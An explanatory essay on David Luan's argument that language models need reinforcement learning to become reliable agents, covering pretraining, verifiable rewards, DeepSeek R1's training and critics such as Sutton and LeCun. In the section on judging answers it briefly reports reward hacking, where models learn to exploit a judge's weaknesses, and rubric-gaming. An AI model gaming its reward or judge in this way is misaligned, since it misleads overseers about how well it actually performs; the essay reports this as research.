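# David Luan on reinforcement learning beyond pretraining and reasoning models

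## David Luan's career and the stages of training a language model

David Luan is an AI researcher who led engineering at OpenAI, founded the agent company Adept and later ran a research lab at Amazon. He argues that a language model trained only to predict the next word of existing text can imitate people but cannot reliably act for them. He thinks it must learn to act reliably through reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and error, first on problems whose answers a computer can check and then in simulated versions of the software that people use at work.

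### Career

Luan joined OpenAI in 2017 as roughly its thirtieth hire. He told Heath (2025), in *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*, that he led its research and engineering teams until the middle of 2020. OpenAI relied heavily on RL then, and one of its large projects trained a program to play the video game Dota 2. By the time Luan left, OpenAI had built GPT-2 and GPT-3, language models that got their abilities from predicting the next word in large amounts of text. He helped write the GPT-2 paper and demonstrated the model to Microsoft's executives before Microsoft invested in OpenAI.

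His thesis draws on both kinds of work. In the Latent Space podcast interview *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, he said that the RL projects had given OpenAI a clear way to state the problem: there is a goal, and the system tries to collect as much reward as it can. A language model does not come with such a goal, but by copying it picks up what people already know, all of which a program that starts RL from nothing has to rediscover.

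After OpenAI, Luan spent about a year at Google, where he led the work on large language models, including PaLM, and co-led the Google Brain research group. He left thinking Google had spread its computing power too thinly. Researchers there had credits for using chips, and anyone who wanted to train a giant model had to talk 19 or 20 colleagues out of running their own jobs.

Luan started Adept in January 2022 to build an agent, a model that pursues a goal through many actions and reacts to what each action changes. The agent was meant to use a screen, mouse and keyboard as a person does. Adept's first demonstration, ACT-1, came out that September and carried out requests in a web browser. The company raised about $420 million and sold to businesses, mostly for dull, repetitive office work. Luan told Latent Space that agent demonstrations at the time worked perhaps 60% of the time, which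 was no use to these customers. One customer's workflow ended with sending out a truck, so a mistake by the agent wasted a driver's day.

In 2024 Amazon hired Luan and other leaders of Adept and licensed the company's technology. Luan told Heath he made the move because he thought each research problem remaining on the way to general intelligence would need a computing cluster costing tens of billions of dollars, which Adept could not afford. That December he and Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley professor known for his work on RL and robotics, announced the Amazon AGI SF Lab in San Francisco. In the announcement, which Amazon published, they named combining language models with RL as one of the bets that excited them most. The lab's first big release, in March 2025, was Nova Act, a model and toolkit for building agents that work in a web browser. Luan left in February 2026, as GeekWire reported,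 and Amazon closed the lab that July, according to AI Engineer's *Agents, codebases, and teams*.

### The interviews

Luan has set out his views mainly in conversation. Three interviews matter most:

- Latent Space, March 2024, when he was chief executive of Adept. It covers his years at OpenAI and Google and has the fullest account of why he wanted to build agents.
- Unsupervised Learning's *David Luan* (2025), from February of that year, when the Amazon lab was about two months old. It holds his clearest argument for joining language models to RL.
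- The Verge's podcast Decoder, August 2025, with Alex Heath as host. Here Luan describes how the Amazon lab trained its agents.

In these interviews, Luan offers conclusions, anecdotes and analogies, but not the details a paper might give, such as how many tasks a model trained on or how it performed without a given ingredient. He was also building or selling agents at the time of each interview. He told Latent Space that Adept had no room for new customers that quarter, and he finished with reasons to work there. He told Heath that businesses using Nova Act saw reliability above 95%, compared with an average of about 60% for other agents, but he named no test for either number.

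Luan told Latent Space that progress would come from combining the text-trained model with the lessons of the RL years six months before OpenAI released o1, which counts in his favour. Released in September 2024, o1 was the first widely known language model to get its reasoning ability from large-scale RL. Luan says that he and a few colleagues held this view as early as 2020, but the only evidence for that is his recollection in these interviews.

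### Reading, worked examples and practice

Luan explains the stages of training a language model with a comparison that he credits, a little unsurely, to Andrej Karpathy, another early OpenAI researcher. In a post that the blogger Limboy reproduces, Karpathy divides a textbook into three kinds of material. Most of the book is exposition, and reading it corresponds to pretraining. Worked problems, in which an expert shows the whole solution for the student to imitate, correspond to supervised fine-tuning. The practice problems at the end of the chapter correspond to reinforcement learning (RL). They come with a final answer but usually no solution, so the student has to try things until something works. Karpathy thought that models had been trained a great deal in the first two ways and had only begun to be trained in the third.

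Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position the model gives a probability to each token that might come next, and the training program looks up which one actually does. The loss, which is the number that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that actual token:

loss at position t = −log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

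Here xₜ is the actual token and x₁ to xₜ₋₁ are the tokens before it. If the model gave the actual token a probability of 1, the loss is zero. At a probability of one half it is about 0.69, and at one in a hundred about 4.6, so confident mistakes raise the loss most. The program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over a very large body of text. *Definitions*, the appendix to an online textbook on language-model training, explains that the probability of a whole text is the product of these next-token probabilities. Lowering the summed loss is therefore the same as raising the probability the model gives to the existing text.

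Luan described pretraining to Heath as a reward for getting the next word right and a penalty for getting it wrong. That is fine as a first approximation, but it blurs the difference between pretraining and reinforcement learning, which his argument depends on. In pretraining, the text is fixed in advance, so the model's predictions don't change the words that follow.

The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives an example from early work with GPT. The user asked for a French translation of "The small dog", and the model replied, in English, that the small dog crossed the road. This is a reasonable continuation of the text, but it isn't the translation the user wanted.

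Post-training is everything after pretraining. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and RL with verifiable rewards.

Supervised fine-tuning keeps the loss from pretraining but changes the data. The model now trains on instructions paired with good responses, often written by people. For one part of a collection called Aya, 3,000 fluent speakers of 65 languages wrote 204,000 such examples. Jurafsky and Martin point out that fine-tuning costs a small fraction of what pretraining does because the datasets are so much smaller. For an agent, an example can be a record of someone using a computer. Luan calls this kind of learning behavioural cloning, which means learning to act by copying recorded examples of what others did. He also applies the term to pretraining, because there too the model copies what people have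 produced.

In preference tuning, people see two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and a separate model learns to predict their choices. In the best-known version, RL from human feedback, that model then provides the reward. Lambert credits preference tuning with much of the direct, conversational manner that made ChatGPT easy to use.

### How reinforcement learning works

In RL, the model learns from its own attempts. The full record of one attempt is a trajectory, which lists in order each situation, the action the model took, and any reward it received. When a model works on a maths problem, the situation is the question plus whatever the model has written so far, each action is one more token, and the reward comes once, for the final answer. When an agent works on a computer, the situation is what is on the screen and the action is a click or some typing.

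The aim is to find the parameters θ that make the expected total reward as large as possible:

J(θ) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ]

The r's are the rewards along one trajectory, and E is the average over trajectories the model produces. Using the model's own output is the big change from pretraining, where the average is over text that people wrote.

In the simplest algorithms, the program again raises the log-probability of a sequence of tokens or actions, but the sequence is one the model tried, and the program multiplies the adjustment by the reward. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, successful attempts become more likely and failed ones change nothing. Most systems first subtract the average reward, so that attempts below the average become less likely. This method works without a demonstrated solution, as long as somebody can recognise one.

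The same arithmetic explains why RL comes last. A model that never succeeds earns no reward, so there is nothing to reinforce. Pretraining and fine-tuning must first bring the model to the point where it sometimes succeeds on its own. Lambert cites several reports that RL for reasoning became workable only with the leading models of about 2024 onwards, which suggests that earlier models had not reached that point.

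### Verifiable rewards and reasoning models

A verifiable reward is one that an automatic check can give. Lambert's example is the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The model writes out its working and puts the final answer in a box, a short program extracts the number, and the reward is 1 if the number is 77. For code, the check is usually a set of tests. Tests for a function that returns Fibonacci numbers might call it with 0, 1 and 10 and check that it returns 0, 1 and 55. They accept any correct way of writing the function. The program or model that does the checking is called the verifier.

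A good explanation of opportunity cost is clear, accurate and complete, but no short program can check an answer for those qualities, so the reward has to come from a model of human preferences. Most office work falls between this kind of task and tasks that a program can check. A program can check whether an invoice is in the right account, but it will have more trouble judging whether an email to an unhappy supplier was tactful.

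Lambert describes training on verifiable rewards as a short cycle of sampling several answers to each of many questions, adjusting the model towards the correct ones, and returning to the same questions. This kind of RL can go over the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times, while ordinary fine-tuning goes over its data once or twice.

A reasoning model is one that has gone through a lot of this training and writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's o1 was the first, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1, whose weights anyone can download. A reasoning model may write out a chain of thought even when the task hardly needs one. When Lambert asked two DeepSeek models for a short poem about a goldfish, the ordinary one wrote the poem straight away, while R1 first wrote several paragraphs of notes on possible images, verbs and stanza lengths.

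AI researchers once gave RL a minor role. In 2016 Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, compared machine intelligence to a cake, in which learning from unlabelled data is the cake itself, supervised learning is the icing and RL is the cherry. Lambert now regards RL as essential to making the leading models, a mainstream view that Luan shares.

### Environments

Luan told Unsupervised Learning that a reasoning model solving a maths problem takes only one step, giving an answer, however long it thinks. An agent takes many steps, and it has to foresee what each will do, back out of mistakes and understand that the delete button is dangerous. To practise this, it needs an environment, a simulated setting in which its actions have effects and it receives a score. People in the field also call these environments gyms, after OpenAI Gym, an early collection of video games and robotics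 exercises such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. Luan wants to replace such exercises with imitations of accounting programs, medical record systems and other software people use at work.

In the textbook analogy, Karpathy wrote that the practice problems always come with the final answer, while Luan's retelling was that they "maybe" have an answer in the back of the book. This small change matters because arithmetic and code problems have an answer, or at least a test, but for much of what people do at work, somebody would first have to build the verifier. Luan calls that a much harder problem than checking a proof or running some code.

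### What Luan means by AGI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no agreed definition. When Luan worked at OpenAI, the company defined it as a system that outperforms people at economically valuable tasks. Luan dislikes definitions built on replacing people. In February 2025 he told Unsupervised Learning that AGI is a model that can do anything useful a person does on a computer, and can learn to do such a thing as fast as a human generalist can. He thought neither ability was very far off, but expected society to take much longer to put such models to use.

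Luan defines AGI in terms of computers for a practical reason. He told Latent Space that if AGI means doing what people do on computers, then "you have an environment." Software can be copied, reset and run many times, which learning by trial and error requires. The definition leaves out physical work. Six months later, he described the goal to Heath as a model that could help a person do anything they want to do on a computer, which is a weaker goal because the person may still do part of the job.

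The requirement about speed of learning is harder for Luan's own method to meet. A model could in principle learn every common office task through long practice in simulators, and so do anything useful on a computer, but still need a thousand attempts to learn an expenses system that a new employee would be expected to learn in far fewer.

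## Whether predicting the next word can produce an agent

Luan thinks next-word prediction alone won't produce a good agent, for two reasons. He thinks a model trained this way can't discover anything people haven't already written down. He also thinks it copies what people do without learning why they do it, and so goes wrong in unfamiliar situations. He tends not to separate these in interviews, but they are different problems. For example, an agent that files expense claims has to be reliable even though it has nothing to discover.

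### New knowledge

Luan told Unsupervised Learning that next-token training by definition penalises a model for discovering new knowledge, because new knowledge was not in the training set. Part of this follows from the loss. Suppose a question appears 100 times in the training text, answered 90 times with the same wrong answer and 10 times with the right one. If each answer is a single token, the model gets its lowest average loss, about 0.33, by giving the wrong answer a probability of 90% and the right one 10%. If it discovered the right answer and swapped the two probabilities, its loss would rise to about 2.08. Under RL with a verifier, the average reward is the probability of the right answer, so training pushes that probability towards 100%.

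"By definition" is too strong, though, because the loss depends only on contexts in the training text. In other contexts, the model's output depends on how it generalises, and the best way to predict many examples is often to learn a rule that also covers cases outside the data. Three-digit addition is a good test because there are 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers. In the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown and colleagues reported that the model got about 80% of such sums right after a few examples in the prompt. They searched the training data for 2,000 of the test sums and found only 17 of them.

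Working out a sum that nobody has written down is a modest kind of discovery, since the answer follows from a rule people already know. Luan put his point more carefully in September 2022, on a panel that Motamedi (2022) transcribed in *Words into Action*. He said that better training only makes these models better at representing the training distribution, and that they also need to gather information and try things out. This version holds up, because a language model can produce a statement that is new and true, but next-token training gives it no way to check whether the statement is true.

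Luan's example of real discovery is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He told Heath that it played huge numbers of simulated games against earlier versions of itself and earned reward for better strategies. His description leaves out the first stage, in which DeepMind trained a network on about 30 million recorded positions to predict the moves of strong human players. Self-play came next, and during real games a search program looked ahead through possible moves and replies. In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo's 37th move startled the commentators. AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing it at about 1 in 10,000, so a program that only imitated people would almost never have chosen it.

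AlphaGo therefore shows that RL and search can go beyond imitation, at least in Go. But a computer can simulate Go exactly, and the winner is clear, whereas most office work is harder to simulate and its results are harder to judge.

### Why RL alone was not enough

Luan thinks training on text is still worthwhile even if RL can find new things. He argues that a program starting from random parameters, as DeepMind's early Atari players did, would take far too long to rediscover human language, let alone how to file a tax return.

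A rough calculation supports him. Suppose a task takes ten clicks and each screen offers 20 things to click. Random clicking completes the task about once in 10 trillion attempts. A model that has read enough to choose the right click 90% of the time completes it in about 35% of attempts, which gives RL plenty of successes to reinforce. Luan called copying people a "giant shortcut" when he told Latent Space about an argument with a Berkeley professor who thought building AGI would take as much computation as evolution had used.

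In 2016 OpenAI was building Universe, a platform that put games and other applications into one framework for training agents. Jim Fan, who worked on part of it and later joined Nvidia, recalled in Sequoia Capital's *Jim Fan on Nvidia's Embodied AI Lab* that RL worked on specific tasks but did not generalise.

Go is again the exception. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) started from random play and used no human games. After 4.9 million games of practice, it won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee. Human examples are therefore a way to reduce practice, and Luan's objection to pure RL amounts to saying that it needs too much. That's a good objection for office software, where a single attempt can take minutes and a program acting at random would almost never succeed.

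### Copying without knowing why

Luan told Heath that a language model never learns why the next word is right, only that it tends to follow words like the ones before it. He compared this to cargo culting, or copying the outward form of something in the hope of getting its effects. An agent needs to learn that if it does one thing, another will follow. Borrowing an analogy from Karpathy, he said nobody would train a tennis player by spending 99% of the time on videos and 1% on playing. He told Unsupervised Learning that when people asked early language models to order a pizza, the models pretended to be a Domino's employee.

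He also said that these models go badly wrong when they reach a situation they have never seen. Robotics researchers had studied this problem, called compounding error, for years. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed it in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Experts seldom make mistakes, so recordings of them contain few examples of recovering from one. A learner that makes one small mistake can land in a situation the recordings don't cover, where it is more likely to make another.

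Suppose the learner makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while it is in situations an expert would reach. Ross and Bagnell showed that its expected number of mistakes over T steps can grow in proportion to εT² rather than εT. Over 93 steps with a 1% error rate, a learner averages 0.93 mistakes if it always recovers immediately, and about 33 if it never recovers from its first mistake.

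Luan told Heath that a Nova Act customer had automated a 93-step quality-assurance workflow, but he didn't say how often it succeeded. If every step has to work, and each works with probability p independently of the others, the whole workflow succeeds with probability p⁹³. The last three rows below start from the 60% and 95% Luan quoted to Heath and his goal of 99%.

| Success per step | Roughly one failure in | Success over 93 steps |
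|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 steps | 39% |
| 99.45% | 180 steps | 60% |
| 99.945% | 1,800 steps | 95% |
| 99.989% | 9,300 steps | 99% |

Going from 60% to 95% therefore means making a tenth as many errors. However, steps in real software are not independent. An unfamiliar pop-up window may stop the agent on every run, and then retrying doesn't help. A good agent may also notice and fix its mistakes. If it gets 99% of steps right and repairs nine in ten of its errors, it completes the 93 steps about 91% of the time, up from 39%. Luan therefore has good reason to emphasize teaching agents to back out of mistakes.

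Compounding error does not by itself show that agents need RL, because imitation learning can also reduce it. In 2011 Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon published a method for this called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner attempts the task, an expert labels the right action for each situation it reached, and the learner trains on those corrections together with the earlier data. After several rounds the data covers the learner's own mistakes, and under suitable conditions the errors no longer grow with the square of the task's length. DAgger uses no reward, but an expert has to correct every step, so one attempt at the 93-step workflow needs up to 93 judgements, while RL can learn from a single score at the end.

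Luan's point about cause and effect also has a precise form. In *Shaking the foundations* (2021), Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind explained how a model that predicts sequences can mistake its own actions for evidence. Imagine that an invoice belongs in account A or account B, with equal chances, and that clerks always phone the supplier before filing one. The training records contain the filing but not the phone call. A model trained on them correctly learns that invoices filed under A belong there. When it has to file an invoice itself, it picks A by guesswork, and then carries on as if a clerk had made the choice and A were certainly right. In symbols:

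P(belongs in A | a clerk chose A) = 1

P(belongs in A | do(choose A)) = ½

The "do" marks an action that the model itself takes, and that action is not evidence of where the invoice belongs. Ortega and colleagues showed that training can teach a model this distinction if the feedback covers what the expert would have done in the model's situation. So Luan is right that more recordings of people at work won't fix these failures. Fixing them requires feedback on the agent's own actions, and RL is one way to provide it, often the cheapest.

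### Prediction as understanding

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, argued that a predictor can do more than copy. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March 2023 that to predict the next token well, a model has to understand the reality that produced it. For example, a model can't reliably predict the closing balance on a bank statement without adding up the entries. Sutskever thought a model could likewise work out people's thoughts and feelings from what they write. One could then ask it what a person with far more insight than anyone alive would do, and it might extrapolate an answer.

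This is a good reply to the claim that a language model never learns why. Text is full of reasons, so a model can learn from a manual that deleting an account is permanent without ever deleting one. The reply is less convincing about new knowledge, because someone still has to find out whether the imagined genius is right. Sutskever told Patel that this exact paradigm was probably not AGI's final form, and that if language models fell short economically, the reason would be reliability.

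By November 2025 he had moved closer to Luan's view of pretraining. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he told Patel that data was finite and that a hundredfold increase in scale would not transform everything. He also had doubts about RL. He compared current models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but has a less impressive career than a gifted classmate who practised for 100. If he is right, an agent could master every simulator it trains in and still cope badly with a new piece of software.

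Aakanksha Chowdhery would change pretraining itself. She led pretraining for PaLM, the model Luan's group built at Google, and later joined the start-up Reflection. According to TWIML AI's *Rethinking Pre-Training for Agentic AI with Aakanksha Chowdhery* (2025), she accepts that next-token prediction has limits for multi-step tasks. She proposes redesigning the loss, the training data and the attention mechanism, which lets a model draw on earlier parts of its context. The new data would include trajectories. She also expects abilities such as recovering from errors to emerge with scale.

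Trajectories that include mistakes and repairs would help with compounding error, because expert recordings lack those examples. But somebody has to produce these trajectories, and the web has far more finished documents than records of how people made them. If agents generate the trajectories by trying tasks, and a verifier picks out the successes, Chowdhery's pretraining looks a lot like Luan's RL. Much of the disagreement would then be about when in training to use the data.

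### Experience without human text

Richard Sutton, who invented many of the main methods of RL and shared the 2024 Turing Award, thinks Luan's shortcut is a mistake. He told Patel, in *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, that language models mimic people who have a model of the world, which is not the same as having one. In his view, predicting the next token isn't a goal, because it changes nothing in the world. He also rejects the common view that imitation gives RL a good starting point. He said that prior knowledge is a first guess at the truth, and that a language model has no truth to check its guesses against.

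Patel objected that a language model trained with RL had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so it evidently had the goal of solving the problems. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case because a machine can compute the consequences of its assumptions, whereas it has to learn the consequences of actions in the world. That is a fair warning about generalising from maths to office work, but the objection to imitation still fails. Once a task has a verifier, there is a truth to check against, so we can test whether the model's first guesses succeed more often than chance.

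Sutton's stronger objection is that a model's weights never change while people use it. He raised it in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 interview with his former student and co-founder Khurram Javed. Javed accepted any amount of pretraining, provided the model kept learning afterwards. Both argued that the world is far more complicated than any simulator, and that relying on engineers to build and correct simulators makes human labour the bottleneck. Luan's plan to train agents in imitation workplaces is open to this criticism.

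### LeCun and the AlphaGo reply

Yann LeCun also thinks language models are the wrong base, but he would replace them with a different kind of system. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed one that learns to predict, in abstract terms, how the world will change after an action, then plans by searching for actions with good predicted results. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reported that his start-up, AMI, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 to build alternatives to products like ChatGPT.

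LeCun has also argued that writing one token at a time will inevitably lead to errors in long answers, because every token carries some risk of error and the risk accumulates. This is the 93-step calculation applied to words, and it also assumes that the model never recovers. Patel pointed out to Sutton that models working on maths problems do abandon a bad approach and start again. LeCun's case for planning with a model of the world doesn't depend on this calculation.

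When Unsupervised Learning's host raised LeCun's criticism and asked whether language models could have original thoughts, Luan said there were already counterexamples. He named AlphaGo and some old OpenAI programs that learned to play Flash games and finished levels by slipping through walls. These show that RL can produce behaviour nobody taught. But none of them was a language model, and AlphaGo had what LeCun wants to add, a model of what each move leads to and a search through the possibilities. Its programmers could supply that model by giving it the rules of Go. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that he knew of no system that had learned its model of the world and then planned with it.

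AlphaGo therefore doesn't rebut LeCun, but Luan could have cited a better example from OpenAI. In *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (2020), Stanislas Polu and Sutskever used a language model to propose steps in formal proofs, which a program then checked. Some of the model's proofs were shorter than the known ones and were accepted into the Metamath library of formal mathematics. The result is small and comes from a field where a program can check every step, but the language model did find something that was not in its training text. The reasoning models of 2024 were a much larger test.

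### What Luan said before o1

Luan dates his view to 2020, and he told Unsupervised Learning that papers and podcasts going back years recorded his recipe. The record partly supports this. In the 2022 panel, he made the new-knowledge argument and wanted models to try things out, but he didn't name RL as the way to do it. He was most excited about a project to model all the actions people take on a computer, which sounds much like behavioural cloning.

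Luan had included RL in his recipe by the time of his Latent Space interview in March 2024. That June, three months before o1's release, he predicted that models would learn to reason by working in simulated environments, for example with a theorem prover, and generating their own good and bad examples, according to a summary of 20VC's *Why Foundation Model Performance is Not Diminishing But Models Are Commoditising* (2024). According to another summary of the interview, Recall's *Why Nvidia Will Enter the Model Space* (2024), he said that scale alone would not solve reasoning.

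The claim about 2020 is plausible because Polu and Sutskever published their theorem-proving work that September, a few months after Luan left OpenAI. But their paper is evidence only of what his former colleagues were trying. The Latent Space interview is the first interview in which Luan gives the whole recipe.

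## What o1 and DeepSeek R1 showed about reinforcement learning

Luan took the first reasoning models as confirmation of his recipe. In February 2025 he said on Unsupervised Learning that AI researchers first work out how to make a system smarter and then how to make it cheaper. OpenAI's o1 was an example of the first step and DeepSeek's R1 of the second. AI shares had just fallen sharply on the news of R1, but Luan thought investors should have reacted the opposite way, because people buy more intelligence when the price drops.

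That August he told Heath that DeepSeek had caught up by going straight to reasoning models without taking every intermediate step. He said a new training recipe gives newcomers an opening because work on the old one holds back the established labs. This is only partly right. DeepSeek may have skipped some steps, but it still relied on pretraining. It built R1 from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that it had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

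R1 is the better evidence of the two, since OpenAI published little about how it trained o1, while DeepSeek described its method in detail.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek began with an experiment called R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). DeepSeek trained the base model directly with RL, without first giving it worked examples of reasoning. It used a fixed prompt to instruct the model to reason before answering. Two automatic checks, weighted equally, rewarded correct answers and the right format. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions per training step, or about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps.

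The algorithm was group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each answer with the others in its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, G is the number of answers, and std is the standard deviation. Aᵢ is the advantage, which sets how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from that answer. Suppose the model writes eight answers, and the two correct ones get a reward of 1 while the other six get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question.

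The advantages then go into the quantity that training tries to raise:

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ ( min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Aᵢ) − β·D ) ]

ρᵢ is the probability of answer i under the updated model, divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. J goes up when good answers become more likely and bad ones less likely. The clip function removes the incentive to push ρᵢ far from 1 in a single update, so one lucky answer can't change the model too much. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for drifting. DeepSeek set β at only 0.001 and replaced the reference copy every 400 steps, so the model could end up a long way from where it started.

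An older algorithm called PPO trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict the reward. GRPO doesn't need this second network. GRPO probably wasn't essential, though, because a carefully tuned PPO nearly matched it on maths problems in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the longer version of the paper.

R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%. The model's reasoning also grew longer, and the model started to check its work and try other approaches without being shown how.

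R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through. To train R1, DeepSeek started with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then did RL, fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, and finished with more RL. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, hardly more than R1-Zero, so the extra stages mainly improved readability and general helpfulness.

RL built on reasoning that the base model had already seen in pretraining. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the pretraining data held a lot of maths and code, and also many web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it didn't include those answers deliberately. The base model could imitate the reasoning in this data and RL could pick out what worked, which is roughly the division of labour Luan had proposed.

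### Judging answers and producing them

Luan's theory, as he told Unsupervised Learning, is that this works because models are better at judging whether they have done a good job than at doing one. In his account, RL exploits that gap by forcing a model to keep trying until it judges its own answer to be good.

R1-Zero doesn't test this theory, because its reward came from answer keys and code tests. Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek deliberately kept model judges out of the reasoning training because they had seen that, in long runs, a model learns to exploit its judge's weaknesses, which researchers call reward hacking.

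DeepSeek did use judges to make R1 more helpful in general, since a request for a short story has no correct answer to check against. DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order, and the company trained a reward model on 66,000 such pairs. DeepSeek used these rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because more might have led to reward hacking. Even so, R1's score on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, rose from 75.6% to 92.3% in that stage.

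This looks like good support for Luan, but some of the gain may come from learning to produce answers that language-model judges score highly. A language model also grades Arena-Hard, and DeepSeek had used Arena-Hard's prompt format to produce the preference pairs.

A rubric, or list of specific points to check, leaves the judge less room for error than a request for an overall mark. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues (2025) trained models with rubrics, and these did better on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, than models trained on a judge's overall score. But somebody has to choose the points in the rubric, and the model can learn to satisfy all of them and still give bad advice.

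The gap Luan describes also varies a lot between tasks. Checking a finished sudoku takes a minute, while solving one takes much longer. A contract clause can read well but fail in court years later, and spotting the problem takes about as much legal knowledge as drafting the clause properly. RL against a model's own judgement should work well for tasks like sudoku but, I expect, much less well for drafting contracts.

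### From maths to fuzzier work

The interviewer asked Luan whether models would become exceptionally good at maths and code and still be unable to tell a joke. Luan answered that models generalise better than people think. He gave more modest evidence for this, citing signs that practice on checkable problems helps with slightly fuzzier ones in a similar domain.

Guo and colleagues tested R1 at several points in its training, including just before and just after the first round of RL, which focused on reasoning.

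| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 59.0 | 74.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice exam questions) | 74.1 | 83.8 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 6.7 | 25.6 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | 50.1 | 55.8 |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | 77.0 | 73.2 |

The MMLU-Pro result supports Luan's argument, because that test includes questions on law and health. But those questions are multiple-choice, and DeepSeek's RL data included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions. On open-ended requests, one score rose a little and the other fell. So the reasoning training transferred well to other questions with a right answer, but hardly at all to work that people judge by preference.

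Transfer can also fail between reasoning domains. According to *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026), a model that learns through RL to solve its training problems with the intended strategy may still fall back on a brittle one in an unfamiliar domain. A good score on the training problems wouldn't reveal this.

### New ability or better reliability

Luan wanted RL because he thought it could discover things that imitation could not. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, questioned whether RL with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, does this at all. They compared models before and after RL using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then:

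pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An invented example with two problems shows why the choice of k matters.

| | Success on A | Success on B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 5% | 1% | 3% | 96% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

RL has made this model far better on a single attempt, yet it can now solve only one of the problems.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in maths, code and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k rose to the tens or hundreds. On a maths test called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its RL-trained version by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' results. The researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 of the hardest problems it had solved in one set, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning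 for 24 of them.

They also tested distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a stronger model's written reasoning. The distilled model beat its base model at every k. So distillation added new abilities while RL made existing ones more reliable, which is nearly the opposite of what Luan's argument implies.

Nvidia researchers replied in 2025 with the ProRL paper, which argued that RL can expand what a model can solve if training runs long enough. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) suggests that prolonged training helps most in domains where the base model starts out weak, which could explain both results. On familiar maths, the model may have little left to learn.

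Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) objected to the measure itself in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. If a model gets one of eight practice answers right, its estimated success rate is 12.5%, so its pass@256 is already practically 100%. Further practice on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied, which can make it fail other problems. In their experiment, continuing training from the fifth pass through the data to the twentieth raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% but cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

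The total can therefore fall even when a model learns to solve new problems. Chen and colleagues tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary RL, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. When the researchers trained only on problems with no successful practice attempts, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's.

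This is good evidence that RL can widen the range of problems a model solves in practice. It doesn't show that the model lacked the ability before RL, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) addressed GRPO's inability to learn from a group of answers that are all wrong. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems at or just past the limit of what the model could solve, fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions, and then ran RL. The few demonstrations gave RL correct answers to reinforce. Average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models, while ordinary RL lowered it by half a point. The result supports what Luan had told Unsupervised Learning, that human examples would remain important for teaching a model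 the basics of a task.

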